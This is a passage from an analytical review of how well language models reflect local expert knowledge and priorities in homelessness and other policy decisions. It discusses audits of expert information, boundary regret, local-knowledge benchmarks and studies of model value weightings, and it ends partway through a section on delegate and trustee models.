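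Let *X* be the recorded data that an algorithm could use, *Y* the outcome, and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing to the recorded data, then

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that, among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's prediction is unrelated to what happens. The test checks this by swapping predictions:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
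2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, give each case the prediction that the expert made for the other one.
3. Count the errors in the new set of predictions.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If an expert uses only the recorded data, swapping their predictions for two cases with identical data should improve the predictions as often as it makes them worse. If swapping nearly always makes them worse, the expert must be able to tell such cases apart using information the algorithm doesn't have.

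Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and could consult a standard risk score based on nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back.

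Judged only on accuracy, the doctors did worse than the score. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

However, in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have reduced accuracy in 42 pairs and improved it in only 2. In the other pairs, it would have made no difference. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine characteristics, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and a split this lopsided in the doctors' favour would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors were evidently using something else, possibly whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't part of the score.

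The test's result depends on which data the researchers give the algorithm. These doctors knew things that the nine numbers didn't include, but the full medical record might have given an algorithm some of that information. The audit also needs outcomes and closely matched cases, so it wouldn't work on the homelessness rankings, which have no outcomes. It would be better suited to caseworkers' decisions about individual households, because a city might have hundreds of pairs of households with similar intake forms.

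Those decisions would raise a further problem, because caseworkers affect what happens to a household as well as predicting it. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, extend the audit to decisions like these, using data on student advisors at Georgia State University. The university's advising software flagged at-risk students, and the advisors met them and decided what to do. One student had a medical condition that made it painful or difficult to walk far, so the advisor put together a timetable with classrooms close together. The software had no data on the condition.

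Schechtman and colleagues count an action as "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and that information is part of why it helps. A course that would benefit every student equally therefore doesn't qualify. They prove that records of students, actions and outcomes alone can never establish that an action meets these conditions, because other causes could have produced the same records. The swap test can only identify actions that might qualify.

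Advisors recorded twenty types of action, and five passed. Two of these were linked to good outcomes. Students who worked on a degree plan with their advisor tended to get higher grades, and students who received a recommended timetable were more likely to enrol for the next term. The other three, such as discussing problems with a student's progress, were linked to lower grades. The advice may have done harm, or advisors may have noticed students in trouble who weren't identified in the data and helped them, but not enough to bring them up to the average.

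The positive results also have other possible explanations. Students who ask for help with next term's timetable are probably planning to come back anyway. Because the five types that passed make up 67% of advisors' actions, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of actions were plausibly targeted by experts. That estimate includes any routine actions of those types. All five results also only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

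The advisors' written notes strengthen the case because they describe how students' money problems, career plans and personal circumstances affected the advice. This is a good reason to collect experts' explanations along with their rankings when studying homelessness policy.

The advising programme also illustrates why local context matters for policy. In a randomised trial at eleven institutions, it had significant benefits only at Georgia State. Someone who knew only the programme's design would have had trouble predicting that.

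### When extra knowledge changes the decision

An expert may know something relevant that a model doesn't and still recommend the same policy. Knowledge has value for a decision only if it changes which action is best, so Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that audits like the one by Alur and colleagues measure the wrong thing for anyone deciding whether to consult a human.

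They measure this with a quantity that they call boundary regret. Start with the action that looks best given the model's beliefs. Then update those beliefs with what the expert says. Boundary regret is how much worse the original action now is than the best one available:

boundary regret = value of the best action under the new beliefs − value of the original action under the new beliefs

If the original action is still the best, boundary regret is zero. Shah and colleagues prove that the average boundary regret, over everything the expert might say, equals the value of asking. The proof assumes a fixed list of actions and correct updating of beliefs.

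In a made-up example, a non-profit has to choose between rent vouchers and container homes. The vouchers will house 200 people if local landlords accept them and 40 if they don't. The containers will house 100 people either way. A model estimates a 70% chance that landlords will accept the vouchers. A local expert has talked to the landlords, and the non-profit can ask her what they said.

| | Chance of this report | Chance that landlords accept | People housed by vouchers, on average |
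|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking the expert | – | 70% | 152 |
| She reports good news | 75% | 80% | 168 |
| She reports bad news | 25% | 40% | 104 |

Before asking the expert, the non-profit should choose vouchers, which would house 152 people on average, compared with 100 for containers. If she gives bad news, the chance that landlords will accept the vouchers falls from 70% to 40%. That change is large enough that an audit would rightly find she knows something important. But the vouchers would still house 104 people on average, slightly more than the containers. The non-profit should choose vouchers whatever she says, so asking her would not improve this decision.

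Now suppose that the non-profit cares about support as well as numbers. The container homes come with social workers on site, so it counts each person housed there as 1.2. The containers are now worth 120. Vouchers are still the best choice before anyone asks the expert, but bad news now makes containers better, by 120 − 104 = 16. There is a 25% chance of bad news, so the value of asking is

0.25 × 16 = 4

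or the equivalent of housing four more people. The expert's knowledge is the same in both cases. It became valuable because the non-profit's priorities changed.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in radiology. Using 500 X-rays, they paired an AI program with each of five radiologists on each of five chest conditions, for a total of 25 pairs. For each pair, they treated the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They varied the rewards for correct decisions, which changed how likely a disease had to be before treating it was the better choice. The last column of the table covers the 10% of cases where the program and the radiologist disagreed most.

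| What matters more | Treat if the chance of disease is above | Average correlation between the radiologist's added information and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strong disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors matter equally | 1/2 | 0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Not missing a disease (five times as much) | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| Not treating a healthy patient (five times as much) | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

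Radiologists who added information often also changed the best decision when both errors mattered equally, but almost never when avoiding unnecessary treatment mattered most. In the second case, the program's estimated chance of disease was rarely near the five-sixths threshold for treatment, so a radiologist's opinion was seldom enough to move the estimate across it.

This could help an organisation with little expert time. When both errors were weighted equally and radiologists could review a fifth of the cases, choosing the cases with the highest expected boundary regret raised the average reward per case by 0.16. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to add the most information raised it by 0.09. When unnecessary treatment was weighted most heavily, no method of choosing cases raised the reward much.

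Boundary regret is a reason not to treat agreement on the best policy in the homelessness study as a sign of equal knowledge. In the first version of the voucher example, the expert and the model would recommend the same policy every time, although she knows far more about the landlords. The rest of her ranking might show the difference, but only if it included other policies and the bad news could move vouchers closer to or below them.

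The calculation suits facts well, since they change the chance that a policy will work. It suits other local context less well because Shah and colleagues assume that the available actions and their rewards stay the same. A legal limit may remove an option, and an expert may propose a new one. An expert who explains what container homes would mean to the neighbours at Glòries may also change how good that option is, even if it houses exactly as many people as planned. To include that in the calculation, the non-profit would have to ask her before deciding what to count.

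## What happens when the model is told about the place

Much local knowledge would fit in a prompt, though some is never written down. If a model's preferences differ from a local expert's because the model lacks certain facts, supplying those facts should narrow the gap. Researchers have tried adding as little as two sentences of context and as much as live web search, with mixed results.

### Three reasons for missing local context

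Suppose that investors are buying up the flats in Santa Coloma, and that a Barcelona expert puts Housing First low in her ranking for that reason. A model puts it first. There are three possible explanations:

- Nobody told the model. The scenario doesn't name the city, and the model would have used what it knew about Barcelona if it had.
- The model doesn't know. Nothing in its training text covered the investors.
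- The model knows about the investors but gives the fact no weight.

A researcher could distinguish these by naming the city, quizzing the model about the fact, and then stating the fact in the scenario.

| Explanation | Name the city | Ask the model about the investors | State the fact in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | Ranking changes | Correct answer | Ranking changes |
| Doesn't know | No change | Wrong answer or none | Ranking changes |
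| Gives it no weight | No change | Correct answer | No change |

A model might answer the quiz correctly but fail to recall the fact when ranking policies. It would then change its ranking only once the scenario stated the fact. The test works only with facts that would change the expert's ranking, so a researcher has to ask her for those first.

### Two extra sentences about Johannesburg

In the first version of the homelessness study, Le Coz and colleagues compared the top choices of the four non-OpenAI models (Granite, Mixtral, Llama and DeepSeek) with the Johannesburg expert's on her ten local scenarios and the ten universal ones. Each model answered once with the ordinary prompt and once with two extra sentences. The first sentence gave the setting as Johannesburg, South Africa, and the second was "Please try to take the location into account for your analysis."

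The models generally agreed with the expert more on the local scenarios than on the universal ones. The extra sentences generally raised agreement further, even on scenarios already set in Johannesburg. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that models agree more with the local expert when asked to focus on the context.

The difference between local and universal scenarios may be specific to this expert. GPT-4.1, which wasn't part of this test, showed the same difference with her but not with the South Bend expert.

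The extra sentences also add different things to the two sets. A universal scenario has no location, so the word "Johannesburg" is new information that lets a model use whatever it has learned about the city. If the expert was already picturing Johannesburg when she ranked those scenarios, the prompt may simply have led the models to answer the same question she did. That would be a real improvement, and it fits the "not told" explanation.

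The local scenarios already name the city and give some background, so the sentences add an instruction but no facts. They may have led the models to give more weight to the background, or to draw on more information about Johannesburg from their training. Or they may only have steered the models towards options that sound local, such as ones that name a neighbourhood. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's choices, and some of the new choices will match the expert's by chance.

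With ten scenarios, a model's agreement with the expert could easily rise by chance. If any extra text made a model choose again in three of the ten, with an even chance of matching her each time, both before and after, its agreement would rise about a third of the time, fall equally often, and otherwise stay the same. Improvement in all four models would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but they tend to make the same choices.

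A rise in agreement with one expert is weak evidence of tracking, even if it isn't luck. The two Johannesburg experts often had different favourites, so a model that moves towards one may be moving away from the other. Agreement could also rise because of a stereotype rather than knowledge. If a model associates Johannesburg with crime, the name alone might push it towards security policies, which would raise its agreement with any expert who liked them.

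Trying several city names would be a better test. A researcher could give a model each universal scenario once with each city (Johannesburg, South Bend and Barcelona) as the setting, and once with a neutral request of the same length, such as a request to think carefully. If the model uses information about each city, its agreement with the Johannesburg expert should rise most when the setting is Johannesburg, and likewise for the other two. Experts from all three cities have already ranked these scenarios, so the researcher would only need to run the models.

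That would show whether the name of a city affects the model's answers in the right way. To also test whether its preferences track the experts' judgment, the researcher could write two versions of a Johannesburg scenario, one with thousands of empty flats and one with almost none, and give both to the model and to several local experts.

### What models know about American counties

Naming a city helps only if the model knows something about it. In *LOCALBENCH*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) measured this knowledge with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. They chose counties because these are the smallest US administrative units with consistent social and economic statistics.

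The questions came from three kinds of sources. Census and similar official data provided 6,120 of them, on subjects from median household income to how many residents have lived in the same home for over five years. Another 4,662 came from local news stories and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the news and forum questions from the original text, and a second model filtered out those that were subjective or had no single answer.

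The researchers tested 13 model set-ups, two of them with web search. Another language model marked the non-numerical answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 96% of a sample of 200. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 2% of the true figure.

| Model | Correct answers in words | Correct numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
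| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8% | 12.8% |

Without search, GPT-4.1 got fewer than half of LocalBench's non-numerical questions right. So a lack of local knowledge is a plausible explanation for some of its disagreements with the South Bend experts. It may be just as plausible for Johannesburg and Barcelona, which LocalBench doesn't cover.

The numerical scores understate how much the models know that is useful for choosing a policy. A model that put a county's median income at $61,500 when it was $60,000 would get no credit, although the error would rarely change which housing policy is best. Other questions, such as how much of a county's cropland farmers fertilise, have nothing to do with housing. But the benchmark is also easy in one way, because every question has a published answer.

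Web search had mixed effects. It more than doubled GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions but lowered its score on the others by 11.4 percentage points. With search, GPT-4.1 gave no real answer to about 7% of the non-numerical questions, which could explain up to 7 of those points. The rest of the drop must come from wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. Search improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure compares Pro with search to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without it.

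These are 2025 models, and newer ones are much more practised at searching while they work. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten frontier models with web search on questions about government in different countries and jurisdictions. To find out why a model had failed, the researchers examined its searches and tested it with the right source supplied. They distinguished four kinds of failure: not searching at all, not finding the right source, not basing the answer on it, and misunderstanding it. They attributed 72.1% of failures to problems with retrieval rather than to gaps in what the models had learned in training.

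That is a good reason for a non-profit to paste the council's housing rules into the prompt instead of relying on a model to look them up. Pasting in rules helps less with a question like whether the neighbours at Glòries would accept another container block, because no official page has the answer.

### Facts that are already in the prompt

A model can be given a fact and still make the same choice as before. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) examines this kind of neglect in restaurant recommendations, using nearly a million queries to five models about 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. Even when the models chose from a fixed list of real restaurants, they never recommended 41.5% of them, and all five models overlooked nearly a fifth. The researchers attribute this partly to selective attention, since the models had been given the names.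 But recommending a few favourites from a long list leaves many places out, so the figure isn't proof of poor judgment.

A study of public spending is closer to policy advice. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a national social budget among twelve areas such as pensions, health and housing. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The prompt for Spain described youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis, an ageing population and underfunded long-term care. The prompt for Germany also described an ageing population, as well as more than two million refugees, the cost of changing the energy system and the divide between east and west.

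The researchers conclude that only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 adapted substantially. It gave pensions 25.6% of the Spanish budget and 19.7% of the German one, a larger difference than variation between its runs would explain. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% and 8.0%, so the facts it was given seem not to have affected its allocations.

The evidence is less clear for the other two. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers group with GPT-4o as barely responding, cut the pension share from 16.4% to 13.7%, a change nearly half as large as Claude's. Grok-4 raised spending on migration from 3.4% in Spain to 4.8% in Germany, as one might expect from the sentence about refugees. But the average for all four models also rose by 1.4 points, from 2.1% to 3.5%, so the other three raised it by about as much on average, though one of them could account for most of that increase.

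It's also hard to say how much a model should have changed its budget. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compare the budgets with actual European spending, which they describe as having a fairly consistent structure across countries. If Spain and Germany need similar budgets, GPT-4o was right not to change much, even though both its pension figures were far below the 40% to 45% that European countries typically spend. A panel of Spanish and German experts working from the same prompts would have given the researchers something to compare the changes with. The prompts also changed the country, the size of the budget and the list of problems all at once, so no one can tell which of these Claude responded to.

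### Simulated referendums in Chicago and Houston

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* comes closer to changing only the information given to the model. In its simulated referendums, a model voted on behalf of each of Chicago's 77 community areas. Every policy combined a bus fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers, each at one of three levels. In one condition, the researchers told the model only which area it was voting for, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. In another, they added local data on incomes, household spending and how many people relied on public transport. The policies and their predicted costs and travel times stayed the same.

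The local data affected GPT-4o's votes somewhat, at least on the driver fee. Without the data, a policy with the lowest fare, a 1% sales tax and a driver fee of $0.50 a trip won all ten rounds. With it, that policy won eight rounds, and a version with a $1 driver fee won the other two. The average driver fee in the areas' first choices rose from $0.51 to $0.72.

Claude 3.5 responded differently to the local data. Its first-choice driver fee rose only from $0.55 to $0.58. In their statistical analysis, the researchers also found that the data shifted GPT-4o's rankings towards lower fares and Claude's towards higher ones. Residents can't have wanted both, so the data must have moved at least one model further from their preferences, on average.

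The researchers then ran the referendum in Houston, which has 88 neighbourhoods and far more driving, with about 4% of trips made by public transport compared with roughly 30% in Chicago. GPT-4o didn't receive the extra neighbourhood data, but its votes still produced a different winner than in Chicago, with a lower sales tax of 0.5% and a higher driver fee of $1. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect the model's implicit sensitivity to the two cities' politics and culture.

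A simpler explanation is that the prompts for the two referendums gave different costs and travel times for each policy, which the researchers had calculated separately for each city. GPT-4o could have responded to those numbers without using any knowledge of Houston's politics. Swapping the cities' names while keeping the numbers would have distinguished between the two explanations. It also seems odd that a city of drivers would vote for the highest possible charge on driving. The vote may reflect what GPT-4o would recommend for Houston rather than what Houston would choose. The researchers didn't compare any of the votes with the views of real residents, and they acknowledge that the models' apparent sensitivity to local differences may not match reality.

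### Applying a finding from somewhere else

Local experts often have to decide whether a policy that worked in one place will work in theirs. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this skill. The benchmark contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 published studies in economics and finance, each with a description of its setting. A model has to classify the effect of a policy or other cause as positive, negative, not significant or mixed.

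There are three tasks:

1. Predict the result of a study from its setting. One example is the effect of a minimum-wage increase during a regional recession.
2. Predict the result of a study after seeing what a similar study found somewhere else. The model might learn how subsidies affected the take-up of insurance in rural China, then predict how they affected it on an American health insurance exchange.
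3. Do the same when the researchers have secretly changed the first study's result to a false one.

This has an advantage over the homelessness benchmark because the answer comes from a study of what happened rather than from one expert's opinion. The second task also comes close to testing tracking, because when two studies of similar questions found different results, a good judge has to change the answer with the setting.

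Models generally did this poorly. In the revised version of the paper, 19 models averaged 75% on the second task. Repeating the other study's result would have scored 70%, because most pairs of studies agreed. On the 124 pairs that disagreed, the models averaged 44%, compared with 56% when they weren't shown another study. The finding from elsewhere evidently led them to an answer that didn't fit the new setting.

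The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better than the average. It got 81% of the conflicting pairs right, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. A conclusion about language models as a group would therefore be misleading, and results from older models may be a poor guide to how well newer ones can use local context.

Describing the setting raised the 19 models' average accuracy from 68.0% to 73.6% on the studies they had to predict. But expanding the descriptions from 100 words to 300 improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. The first few facts about a place may be the most useful, or the longer descriptions may have left out what mattered.

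Lee and colleagues also gave some of the questions to three economists, two of whom had co-written the paper. On the third task, the economists answered 23.3% of the questions correctly, and the models whose weights are not public averaged 50.3% on the same questions. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

The comparison is based on only three economists, who gave ten answers each and got seven of the 30 right. They are too few to represent the profession, and the questions weren't limited to their specialities. Doing well on the task also depends more on distrusting the reported result than on knowing the place. Someone who believed the false result and assumed that it carried over would be right only about 10% of the time. In ordinary work, an economist has good reason to believe a published result and can look up the study if it seems wrong.

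On the second task, where the other study's result was genuine, the economists scored 70.0% and the same group of models scored 68.9%. On the pairs with conflicting results, the economists scored 47.2% and the models 36.3%, though this comparison covers even fewer questions. Answering these pairs is most like a local expert's job, because the evidence is sound but comes from a different place.

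## What models and experts put first

A model and an expert given the same facts may still rank policies differently because they have different priorities. Le Coz and colleagues report signs of this in the homelessness study. GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect people from immediate physical harm, while the experts tended to choose policies that help people run their own lives and live among others.

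### The pattern in the homelessness study

Le Coz and colleagues compared the capability tags on the top policy choices of experts and GPT-4.1. The experts often chose policies that restore practical reason, such as skills training, or affiliation, such as peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life, bodily health or bodily integrity.

Whenever GPT-4.1 and an expert picked the same policy, the tags were also the same, so the pattern comes entirely from the cases where they picked different ones. They did so in 29 of 60 comparisons in the revised figures for the local scenarios. With so few cases, a handful of similar dilemmas could account for much of the difference.

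Le Coz and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a South Bend scenario about people who live in their vehicles. GPT-4.1's first choice was a monitored parking lot where they could stay safely. The expert preferred grants to convert buildings or rooms into stable housing for them. The researchers see GPT-4.1's choice as a preference for reducing immediate hazards on a large scale, and the expert's as one for expanding people's capabilities over the long term.

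The grants would serve safety as well as belonging, since a room with a lock is safer than a car and Nussbaum counts adequate shelter as part of bodily health. The two options differ mainly in timing and certainty. The parking lot would give people some protection soon, while the grants would give them much more later, if enough rooms became available.

### The drug scene in Johannesburg

The first version of the paper includes a second case, which the revision leaves out. In a scenario about a drug scene in Johannesburg, the local expert ranked a surge in policing first and GPT-4.1 ranked it last. Their rankings therefore differed on all three pairs of policies that included the surge, so their tau for this scenario was at most 0.

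The policing surge is tagged for bodily integrity, which it is supposed to restore through public order. Bodily integrity is one of the three capabilities that GPT-4.1 generally favours, but here the expert put physical security first and the model put it last. If GPT-4.1 simply gave more weight to bodily integrity than the experts did, it should have favoured the policing surge more than the expert did.

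One explanation is that the "bodily integrity" tag is too broad. It covers both safety from assault and freedom of movement. More police might protect people from violence and also drive drug users off the streets where they sleep. The tag also doesn't specify whose bodily integrity the policy protects. The expert's answer may refer to everyone who has to walk through the area, and GPT-4.1's answer to the people the police would be likely to arrest.

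GPT-4.1 may also have a preference that isn't on Nussbaum's list, such as avoiding coercion. Its choice of the parking lot and its low ranking of the police would both fit a general preference for quick, non-coercive help, or a belief that police surges only move drug markets a few streets away. Two cases aren't enough to decide between these explanations, but the Johannesburg case rules out the simple explanation that models prioritize safety and experts prioritize belonging.

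### From choices to values

The argument that GPT-4.1 and the experts have different priorities has four premises:

1. GPT-4.1's top choices have more tags for life, bodily health and bodily integrity, and the experts' have more for practical reason and affiliation.
2. The tags correctly describe what each policy would mainly do for people.
3. GPT-4.1 and the experts chose policies because of the goods in the tags.
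4. They had the same beliefs about what each policy would achieve.

If all four are true, GPT-4.1 gives more weight to physical protection than the experts do. The first is a small observation, and the other three are assumptions.

The tags may be inaccurate because GPT-4.1 wrote them along with the options. The researchers and domain experts reviewed the scenarios, but a plausible tag may still differ from how a practitioner would describe the policy. For example, a Johannesburg expert might think of a peer-run kitchen as a health service because people hear about the clinic there. To test this, several people in each city could tag the options independently, without knowing who had chosen what. If the pattern depended on GPT-4.1's tags, it would shrink or disappear with the new ones.

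The three capabilities that GPT-4.1 favours are also the first three on Nussbaum's list. GPT-4.1 had to identify each policy's capabilities before ranking, and its preference may reflect the order of that familiar list. An easy check would be to give it the list in a different order.

The assumption that judges choose policies for the goods in the tags is doubtful because most options provide several goods. In the Barcelona dilemma, both the container homes and the Housing First flats offer shelter and support. A judge could choose Housing First because a permanent flat is healthier than a shipping container. A researcher who tagged that option with affiliation would record a preference for belonging, although the judge's reason was health. Judges may also choose an option because it is cheap, quick or popular with the council, and no capability tag covers those reasons.

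### Different beliefs or different values

The assumption of shared beliefs is the most important, because different beliefs about what works can produce the same choices as different values. Suppose that in the South Bend case, everyone agrees that the parking lot would prevent 40 assaults a year. The grants would prevent none directly but would move some people into rooms. The table shows two ways the expert could choose the grants while the model chooses the lot.

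| Explanation | Judge | Rooms expected from the grants | Prevented assaults worth as much as one room | Value of the grants | Value of the lot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs | Expert | 30 | 2 | 60 | 40 | Grants |
| Different beliefs | Model | 5 | 2 | 10 | 40 | Lot |
| Different values | Expert | 15 | 4 | 60 | 40 | Grants |
| Different values | Model | 15 | 1 | 15 | 40 | Lot |

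The first explanation is that the expert and the model weigh rooms against safety in the same way, but the expert knows of landlords who would take the grants. The second is that they expect the same results but value them differently. Both explanations lead to the same choices, so a researcher cannot tell which is right by collecting more choices of this kind.

A researcher can separate differences in belief from differences in values by telling both judges that the grants will produce exactly 15 rooms. If they believe this, they will both value the grants at 30 and choose the lot, provided they had differed only in their beliefs, but they will still disagree if they had differed in their values.

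The researcher can learn more by changing the number of rooms and finding the point at which each judge switches. A judge who thinks one room is worth two prevented assaults will switch to the grants once they produce more than 20 rooms. The expert who thinks a room is worth four will switch above 10, and the model that counts it as worth only one will switch above 40. These switching points reveal the weights directly if the judges accept the stated facts, which may be hard for a local expert who has seen a similar grant scheme fail. The description also has to cover everything the judges value. If it leaves out whether people feel at home in the rooms, each judge will assume an answer, and their different beliefs will affect their choices again.

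Disagreements that seem to be about values are often about something else, such as forecasts or beliefs about causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They sorted the points of conflict into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. Disputes about human extinction and about jobs came mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

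Disputes about AI companions depended more on values and definitions. One guest cited evidence that the companions make people less lonely. Another didn't contest the evidence but doubted that a relationship with a machine was the good that mattered. People who work on homelessness could similarly disagree about whether a safe place to park counts as progress out of homelessness, even if they all expected it to prevent the same number of assaults.

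A study of homelessness experts could use this method if it collected their reasons as well as their rankings. The solution would be partial, because people often don't state their values. Koçak and colleagues report that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them from the rest of the argument.

### The training-data hypothesis

On the universal scenarios, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert's first choice 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the Barcelona expert and 20% for the Johannesburg expert. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that this may be because American writing is over-represented in its training data. They also suggest that public discussion of homelessness in countries with the most online text may have led models to put immediate safety first.

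The researchers call the first idea a hypothesis for further study and recommend research on the second. Their caution is justified because, with only ten scenarios, a gap of 40 points or more between the highest and lowest agreement rates would occur about one time in four even if GPT-4.1 were equally likely to agree with all three experts. Its agreement on local scenarios was also no higher in South Bend than in the other cities.

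The parking case doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly either, because GPT-4.1's preference differs from an American expert's. Le Coz and colleagues could reply that the American public and an American practitioner may have very different views, and that a model is likely to learn more from the public. But then greater agreement with the South Bend expert would no longer be evidence of American influence. A proper test would need models that differ mainly in their training text. Comparing GPT-4.1 with a Chinese company's model, such as DeepSeek V3, isn't enough, because both have probably learned from many of the same English websites.

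### Economic policy with the forecasts fixed

A conjoint experiment is a practical version of the thought experiment about shared facts. Researchers describe many invented options, vary their features independently and measure how much each feature changes people's answers. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) used one to find out what models weigh in economic policy.

Chupilkin asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play a minister or central banker and gave it a two-year forecast for a proposed policy. The forecast had seven parts, each with a higher and a lower version, which makes 128 combinations. Chupilkin used every combination with five kinds of policy, from fiscal stimulus to regulation. The model scored each of the 640 cases 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely adopting the policy.

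| Forecast changed from lower to higher | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Income inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the fiscal stimulus cases. All responded most to unemployment and generally least to growth and inflation. Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left on economic policy.

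The question includes the forecasts, so the model doesn't have to predict whether a stimulus will create jobs. This makes the scores much better evidence of how the model weighs outcomes than the choices in the homelessness study. But the scores also depend on how large Chupilkin made each change. Higher growth meant an extra 2 percentage points instead of 0.5, so even the "lower" forecast was favorable. Higher debt meant 90% of GDP instead of less than 60%. A bigger difference in growth would presumably have had a bigger effect.

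Growth may also seem unimportant because the experiment holds its usual benefits fixed. Economists value growth partly because it tends to create jobs and make debt easier to pay. If the forecast already gives the levels of unemployment and debt, there is less reason to care about growth. Chupilkin had no human comparison group, so the study doesn't establish whether economists would answer the same questions differently.

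The weights also changed with the policy, and they depend partly on the role a researcher gives the model. Higher inflation lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 12.9 points when it played a central banker, compared with 5 to 6 points in the other roles, which is sensible because controlling inflation is a central bank's job. The homelessness prompts used the role of "expert policymaker", which is only one possibility.

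### Comments on American regulations

US federal agencies publish proposed regulations for public comment before making them final. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments. Their benchmark, DOCKETBench, covers 558 sets of proposals and comments. A model reads a proposal and suggests changes. Other language models then extract the claims from these suggestions and compare them with those of real commenters.

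Without extra help, between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched something a person had said about the same proposal. The models covered far more of each proposal than people did, commenting on 78% to 99% of its provisions, compared with 46% for human commenters. Their comments were also more general, with fewer citations and much less personal experience. The differences in argument were large for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5:

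| Type of claim | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues about what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draws on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommends modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Opposes the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

To find out which people the models agreed with, Spangher and colleagues looked at cases where a model and a person had both made a point about the same thing. They defined agreement as the share of these cases in which the two took the same position rather than opposite ones.

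| Model | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | Government, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

The unions' low scores don't necessarily reflect a bias specific to models, because other human commenters also tend to disagree with unions. But people agreed with one another in 75% of cases overall, compared with 43% to 66% for the models.

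The models disagreed with unions for a reason that is surprising given the homelessness study. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, but only 6% of the models' claims were. The models usually argued from procedure and cost, and they opposed claims about safety, health and the environment more often. So a preference for physical safety doesn't seem to be a general trait of language models. These were different models from GPT-4.1, but the task probably matters too. A question about people sleeping in cars brings danger to mind, while a proposed regulation full of section numbers draws attention to technical details.

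Spangher and colleagues similarly suggest that the formal language of a proposal steers models towards the kind of text that lawyers and agency staff write, and away from the concerns of other groups. They didn't test this. A test could rewrite the proposals in plain English and check whether the models raised more of the points that unions and individuals make.

The benchmark also provides some evidence on whether models lack information or have the wrong priorities. Spangher and colleagues conclude that models lack information rather than instruction. Telling GPT-5 to write as a member of various groups, such as a union or a company, raised the share of its claims that matched a person's from 18.1% to 20.3%. Giving it relevant facts from comments on other proposals raised the share to 24.7%.

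That conclusion fits GPT-5 better than GPT-5 mini, which improved by less than two points with the extra facts. With those facts, a larger share of GPT-5's claims matched claims people had made, but it covered only 28.6% of the human claims, down from 37.8%. Since the facts came from earlier comments, they may have conveyed what commenters cared about as well as what they knew.

### Serving voters' long-term interests

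An expert adviser may recommend something that people wouldn't choose for themselves. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model does this, using a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the people she represents would vote, and a trustee votes for what she thinks is best for them.

The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it estimated how good "yes" and "no" would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, it did this for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores with the formula

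U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

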